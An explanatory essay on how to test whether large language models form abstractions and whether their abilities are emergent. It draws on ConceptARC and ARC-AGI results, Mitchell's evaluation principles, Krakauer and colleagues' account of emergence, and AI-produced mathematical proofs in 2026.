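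In a small experiment to test how much the models depended on the numbers, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as # and @, much as Lewis and Mitchell had done with the alphabet, and gave the original ARC puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers think that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual notation. That is plausible, but GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles it had solved before, even though the new color codes had no numerical order to sort by, so number shortcuts can explain only a minority of its successes.

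On images, by contrast, accuracy understates how often the models find the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could fail a task even when they had found its rule. Poor vision does not explain the whole drop in accuracy from text to images, because o3 also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text, where it did so for about 57% of the tasks.

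People and models are also closer than the scores for correct grids suggest. People gave both a correct grid and a clear, intended rule for about 54% of the tasks. The true figure must be higher, since some of the unclear rules were probably right and the 2023 study did not collect rules for wrong grids. But o3's 57% is close enough that the study is evidence that models differ from people in how often they choose humanlike rules, not that they are generally unable to find them.

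### Using the same rule in other ways

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than produce the next grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this into five further tests for each ARC puzzle:

- Write a program that carries out the rule.
- Judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it.
- Invent a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it.
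- Start from a finished grid and find a grid that could have produced it.

They tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC puzzles. The models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the team made, the models passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers report this kind of baseline themselves. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. To check that people could solve the new puzzles, two or three team members tried each one, but only on the ordinary task. More tellingly, models frequently contradicted a rule that they had themselves written correctly as a program.

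### More puzzles, and a look inside the network

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. It also has only ten puzzles per concept. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) addresses both problems with a program that generates new puzzles. The program combines a layout (which objects are in the grid and where), a selector (which of them the rule affects) and an action (what happens to them). For example, a layout with a hollow rectangle, a selector for the objects inside it and an action that colors them green make a puzzle about inside and outside. The researchers generated 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each concept. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand, and an independent annotator named the intended concept for 97%.

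They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It did well on "center" (83%) and badly on "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). It solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

Mondorf and colleagues interpret the 23% as a failure to solve puzzles robustly. Faulty puzzles are not the main reason, because for 69% of the puzzles at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids. But occasional slips also lower the score. A solver that knew every rule but had a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The 2023 data cannot show how people would do by this criterion, because each participant saw only one test grid per puzzle.

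The researchers trained a much smaller network from scratch on the new puzzles. It got 18% of the test grids right with three examples of each puzzle and 77% with 24, which was more than any of the LLMs achieved with three. The 77% shows that a network can learn these rules well if it sees enough examples, but it is not impressive by Chollet's standard, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a new skill from little experience.

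The study also bears on Mitchell and Krakauer's question of whether LLMs form something like human concepts. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen's internal activity just after it had read the third example of each puzzle. They measured how often this activity was more similar for two puzzles with the same label than for two with different labels, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the layer where the grouping was clearest, the figure was 73% for puzzles that shared an action, such as recoloring or moving an object, and 65% for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for actions was still 72%.

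So the model represents something that puzzles with different rules and appearances have in common. It groups them more by what happens to the objects than by ideas like "inside and outside", but "remove" and "move" are also abstractions that people use. The evidence is correlational, because Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the internal activity to see whether the answers would change. The model may therefore not rely on these groupings when it solves a puzzle.

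### Where the frontier is now

The best proprietary models score far higher on Chollet's own benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, appeared in 2025, and the winner of that year's public contest solved 24% of its private test set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. At launch, ARC Prize (2026), the organization that runs the benchmarks, reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI.

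By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were within about three points of GPT-6.2 on all three benchmarks.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the software that connects the model to the game. In the setup behind the 100%, the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The same model's score on the same kind of game can thus differ by 30 points because of its memory, which is another case where a score understates what a model can work out. ARC Prize still thinks a truly general AI should manage with the notes alone.

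These results are hard to explain by the kind of shortcuts Beger and colleagues found. A false rule that happens to fit three examples will not get a player through a series of unfamiliar levels, because the game keeps testing it. ARC Prize's September analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that this earlier model needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, full of coordinates, lengths and color numbers. Mitchell's group considers such grid-bound features less abstract than people's concepts, yet Astra used them to learn new games faster than people did, so unhumanlike concepts can generalize well, at least in small grid worlds.

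ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The scores also do not show whether the newest models now choose the intended rules on ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues did not repeat their analysis of rules on models released after o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Mitchell's six principles

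Mitchell thinks the field needs more rigorous methods more than it needs harder benchmarks. In a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, she argued that AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals, which also cannot simply be asked what they understand. She lists six principles in her newsletter post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and discussed them in August 2026 on a podcast, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026):

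1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Investigate the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyze the errors, and value negative results.

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A panel of investigators declared the ability genuine in 1904, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using tiny changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping.

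Her other example shows that the skeptical explanation needs testing too. In 2007, researchers reported that babies who watched a puppet try to climb a hill were more likely to choose a puppet that helped the climber up than one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first group replied in 2015 that the second had changed the scenes in ways that hid the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

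The dispute over letter puzzles, which involved altered alphabets and a test of whether GPT-4 could count, is one of the few exchanges of this kind about LLMs, and the ConceptARC research has not yet had one. By Mitchell's own second principle, the finding about unintended rules needs a control in which people solve the puzzles from grids of numbers, as the models did. If people also began to sort shapes by color code, the difference between them and the models would come from the input format.

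## Emergence: when a capability counts as intelligence

Mitchell's advice to investigate the mechanism behind a performance also applies to the popular claim that new abilities emerge as LLMs grow. She and David Krakauer examined this claim with the neuroscientist John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins University in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They argue that even a sudden rise in test scores does not show emergence unless researchers also find a new and simpler organization inside the network that explains the scores. Skill that rests on such an organization is an emergent capability, but they argue that it still falls short of emergent intelligence.

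### Sudden jumps in scores

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the claim that large language models have emergent abilities. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. In a standard example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and a model with 175 billion got 80%.

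Part of this jump comes from the scoring, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. Suppose that answers have three digits and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p × p × p. Working backward from the scores gives the accuracy per digit:

| Weights | Whole answers right | Implied accuracy per digit |
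|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Accuracy on whole answers rises eightfold and then tenfold, while accuracy per digit only about doubles each time. The models are also unevenly spaced in size. Going from 6 to 13 billion weights is about one doubling, and going from 13 to 175 billion is almost four. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling in the first interval and 13 in the second, so it improves more slowly during the apparent jump. Carrying makes real digits depend on each other, and some sums have four digits, but the calculation shows how steady gains can look sudden.

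Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when they gave partial credit. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit can be too generous. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Their survey also cites Du and colleagues, who scored models by the probability each model gave to the correct choice and still saw jumps in performance on two benchmarks.

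Both sides may be partly right. Zhao and colleagues (2026), as described by Berti and colleagues, trained at least 200 small networks at each size on counting and addition, varying the random seed. Near a certain size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but anyone who trained only one network per size could see a jump. Sun and Wang (2025) compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any of them. However, pooling different models could hide jumps within individual families.

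Krakauer and colleagues think no curve of scores can settle whether an ability is emergent. An ordinary program may also start working abruptly when its programmer adds the last missing piece.

### Emergence as a shorter description

In complexity science, emergence means that a system reorganizes so that a shorter description can still predict what it will do. The paper's example is a fluid. A liter of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and a molecular description has to include the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics needs only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables is called coarse-graining.

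The bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules: once someone knows the summary variables, the details add nothing to the prediction. If F is the future flow, S the summary and D the details, then

P(F | S, D) = P(F | S)

The equation holds for the flow, not for the path of a single molecule. Many useful summaries satisfy it only approximately. For example, unemployment and interest rates help predict a recession but leave out much that matters.

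In an LLM, the details are the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network calculates as it processes text. To show that addition had emerged, researchers would have to find a few internal variables, perhaps one for each digit and one for the carry, that predict the model's answers as accurately as all the weights and activations do.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and apply the term emergence when at least some of them hold:

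- **Scaling:** adding more components of the same kind produces a new organization with a shorter description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes abruptly as some variable passes a threshold, as water does when it freezes, and the new state calls for a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms a compressed internal representation and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** the system discovers a small "alphabet" of building blocks from which it can compose a large amount of data.
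- **Generalization:** what the system acquired for one task also helps it with different tasks. For example, groups of neurons that form spatial maps in the brain also process information that has nothing to do with space.

The conditions are harder to check in an LLM than in a crystal. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of the way its many silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody adjusted those atoms one by one. The paper calls such systems "knowledge-out" because their complex behavior comes out of simple parts and rules. Brains, economies and LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, which take their structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight in an LLM to fit human text, so the text may have more or less programmed an impressive skill into the model.

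Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Evolution shaped every bird in a flock, yet the flock's movement has a simple description that no single bird contains. But behavior alone is not enough to show emergence, because a system that had absorbed every detail of its environment might behave just as well without any internal summary. One of the paper's better candidates for emergence comes from a study of a language model whose errors dropped suddenly just as it formed an internal representation of syntax.

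Wolpert and Krakauer (2026), in *The Logic of Emergence*, treat coarse-graining as one special case of emergence and use model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to cover others. An LLM that failed the 2025 test might therefore still count as emergent in some wider sense.

### The network that learned Othello

Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves alone. Although it never saw a board, researchers found a representation of the board in its activations. This illustrates screening off well, because the legal moves depend only on the current position and whose turn it is, so a network that represents the position does not need the history of moves. The example also involves no increase in size and no jump in scores.

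A later study claimed that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules for particular situations, instead of one compact model. If the network used these rules to work out the position and then chose its move from the position alone, the position would still screen off the history, though the calculation would not be economical. But if the rules led straight from the history to the move, the board would be a by-product that the network did not use. According to the paper, there is only weak evidence that the network uses its board, and the case is not a certain example of emergence.

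Newer studies look for mechanisms in ordinary LLMs. Berti and colleagues adopt the 2025 criterion and ask whether a simple circuit tracks an ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behavior, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. They cite a circuit that Yang and colleagues found in 2025, which converts words into abstract symbols, continues the pattern among the symbols, and retrieves the word that fits. This looks much more like a compact mechanism for analogy than a bag of heuristics does. But most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested this way, and the groupings inside Qwen on ConceptARC meet at most the first of the three requirements.

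Mitchell now seems more confident that such mechanisms exist. The 2025 paper called the evidence incomplete, but in July 2026 she told Quanta Magazine that AI systems have "emergent computations that are not easy to find, but they're there". She hopes research on networks' internals will uncover these computations and make it possible to predict the systems' mistakes.

### From capability to intelligence

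A pocket calculator is very capable because its engineers gave it efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic. Krakauer and colleagues do not call it intelligent, because it can't detect that two methods are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems, and note that people often connect these problems by analogy. For example, physicists apply the idea that a quantity falls with the square of the distance to gravity, electric charge and sound.

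The paper sums up intelligence as "less is more", meaning that an intelligent system solves problems quickly, with little energy, using a few ideas that it can modify and explain briefly to others. The paper says LLMs have at best shown emergent capability, and that researchers have little reason to expect more from systems trained to do well on one benchmark after another.

A study of learning in people and monkeys illustrates what the paper means by understanding. The learners had to memorize two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols, one for each of two contexts. Through trial and error, both people and monkeys developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that let them infer which context they were in. People could also acquire this pattern within minutes when someone explained the task in words, so a description as compact as a sentence reorganized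 a large population of neurons.

According to the paper, nobody had yet demonstrated such a reorganization in an LLM. LLMs do follow new instructions immediately, without any change to their weights, but it is not yet known whether an instruction also reorganizes a model's activations into a new structure, as it seems to do in people. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's activations after a verbal rule with those after a long series of examples.

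### Does economy belong in the definition?

There is a good case that using few ideas is part of intelligence. A short rule that works in many cases must capture something they share, so it is likely to work in new cases too. A similar case can be made for learning efficiently, and the paper cites Chollet's definition of intelligence as a related view.

The case for including energy is much weaker. If engineers moved an LLM to a chip that used half the power, the LLM would give the same answers for the same reasons, and it would be odd to call it more intelligent. Humans' low energy use is also partly a result of the pressures they evolved under. The paper calls compact and efficient solutions the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species". A system with fewer limits might need such solutions less, which fits Mitchell and Krakauer's earlier suggestion that there may be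 several modes of understanding.

The paper's contrast between people and LLMs also mixes levels of description. It describes people by their ideas and LLMs by their circuits, and quotes Anthropic researchers on the "massive complexity" behind a model's answers even in simple cases. A neuron-by-neuron account of a person doing the same task would hardly be simpler. The paper notes that people teach mathematics with figures and symbols rather than by sharing synaptic weights, but an LLM that explains a proof doesn't send its weights either. To compare the two fairly, we would need to ask whether LLMs also have a level of compact ideas that screens off the circuits, which researchers studying their mechanisms are trying to find out.

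### The mathematician as analogy-maker

Krakauer and colleagues use mathematicians as their model of intelligence. They describe a gifted mathematician as something closer to an analogy-making system with rather poor calculators, not as "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators." AI systems solved many famous mathematical problems in 2026, so we can now ask which description fits these systems better.

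One of the problems was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by means of polynomials. If a certain determinant, the Jacobian, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then near any given point different inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked by computer a map that Levent Alpöge had announced in July. According to the announcement, Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and Claude Fable, an AI system, had done work that led to the map. It sends (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

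- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can recover the input from the output.

The mathematician Terence Tao doubts that brute force could have found this counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he explains that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the Jacobian to be constant, while three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each).

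The idea behind the formula is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. But if the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, a small change cannot swap their roots, so nearby inputs give different outputs. The formula then restricts this multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that one choice of space works but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why it does.

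Mathematicians worked out this explanation after they had the formula. It shows that the counterexample has a short description, but not that Fable used this description to find it, since a very inefficient search can also produce a result that is short to describe.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP gives more to judge by, because it contains an argument as well as a result. The theorem concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be formed by taking exactly one entry from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum, except that some products get a minus sign. This small difference makes the determinant easy to compute. The theorem is that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the table's size.

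Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23, 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a tool by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. The proof handles one case with an argument about matrix rank and the other by diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. A well-known research program had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry, but the new proof uses almost no algebraic geometry. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), thinks the two companies' proofs use similar techniques and calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book".

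A proof that applies an old idea where experts expected to need elaborate machinery is a good example of doing more with less, even if it only recombines known ideas. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics. Dismissing such a proof as recombination is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, in which adapting an idea from one area to another is the main sign of intelligence.

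### Ideas or search?

In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell discussed a recent AI solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The solution connected two parts of mathematics in an unexpected way, which Mitchell called creative. It also reminded her of EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas and left a person to pick out the few interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong approaches the new model had tried and how it identified the right one.

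Proof checkers resolve only a small part of that question, because they can verify a finished proof but can't identify which half-formed idea is worth pursuing. Human mathematicians try wrong paths too, so searching does not count against a model. The test is how well its ideas guide the search, and the published proofs do not show this. Judging by the results alone, the 2026 systems look more like analogy-makers than collections of calculators, but it is unknown whether they make analogies efficiently.

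The models have also been poor at explaining their results, which counts against them by the paper's standard that intelligent solutions are easy to communicate. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found "tremendous ideas" in the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October but called them "atrociously written". This may be easy to correct. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better write-up of one of the proofs and got it. Aaronson reports that three computer scientists credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas of a faster algorithm for connecting the points of a network at the lowest cost, which they then verified, simplified and clarified themselves.

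Mitchell doubted that success in mathematics would carry over to other fields. She recalled that the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not lead to machines that could do everything else, and said that many questions in physics are open-ended and have no equivalent of a proof to aim for. The comparison has limits, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while the LLMs that do mathematics also write and program. But these LLMs get the most practice and the clearest feedback in fields where a computer can check the answer.

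Krakauer also uses chess in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), where he and his Santa Fe colleague Christopher Kempes argue that science would still have a purpose if machines solved every practical problem first. More people play chess now than before computers became unbeatable, and grandmasters use the programs as coaches. Runners still race marathons although cars are faster. If aliens arrived with complete knowledge of the universe, people might need generations to learn it and would have plenty of interesting work to do. Kempes and Krakauer accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science but think its deeper aim is understanding.

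This is a good argument that people would want to go on doing science, but a weaker one that anyone would pay them for it, since governments fund medical research mainly for the treatments. The argument also shifts the question from whether machines understand to whether people do, and the AI proofs make that a practical problem. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that machine proofs weaken the connection. He proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", which would reward mathematicians for making a result understandable even if a machine had proved it first.
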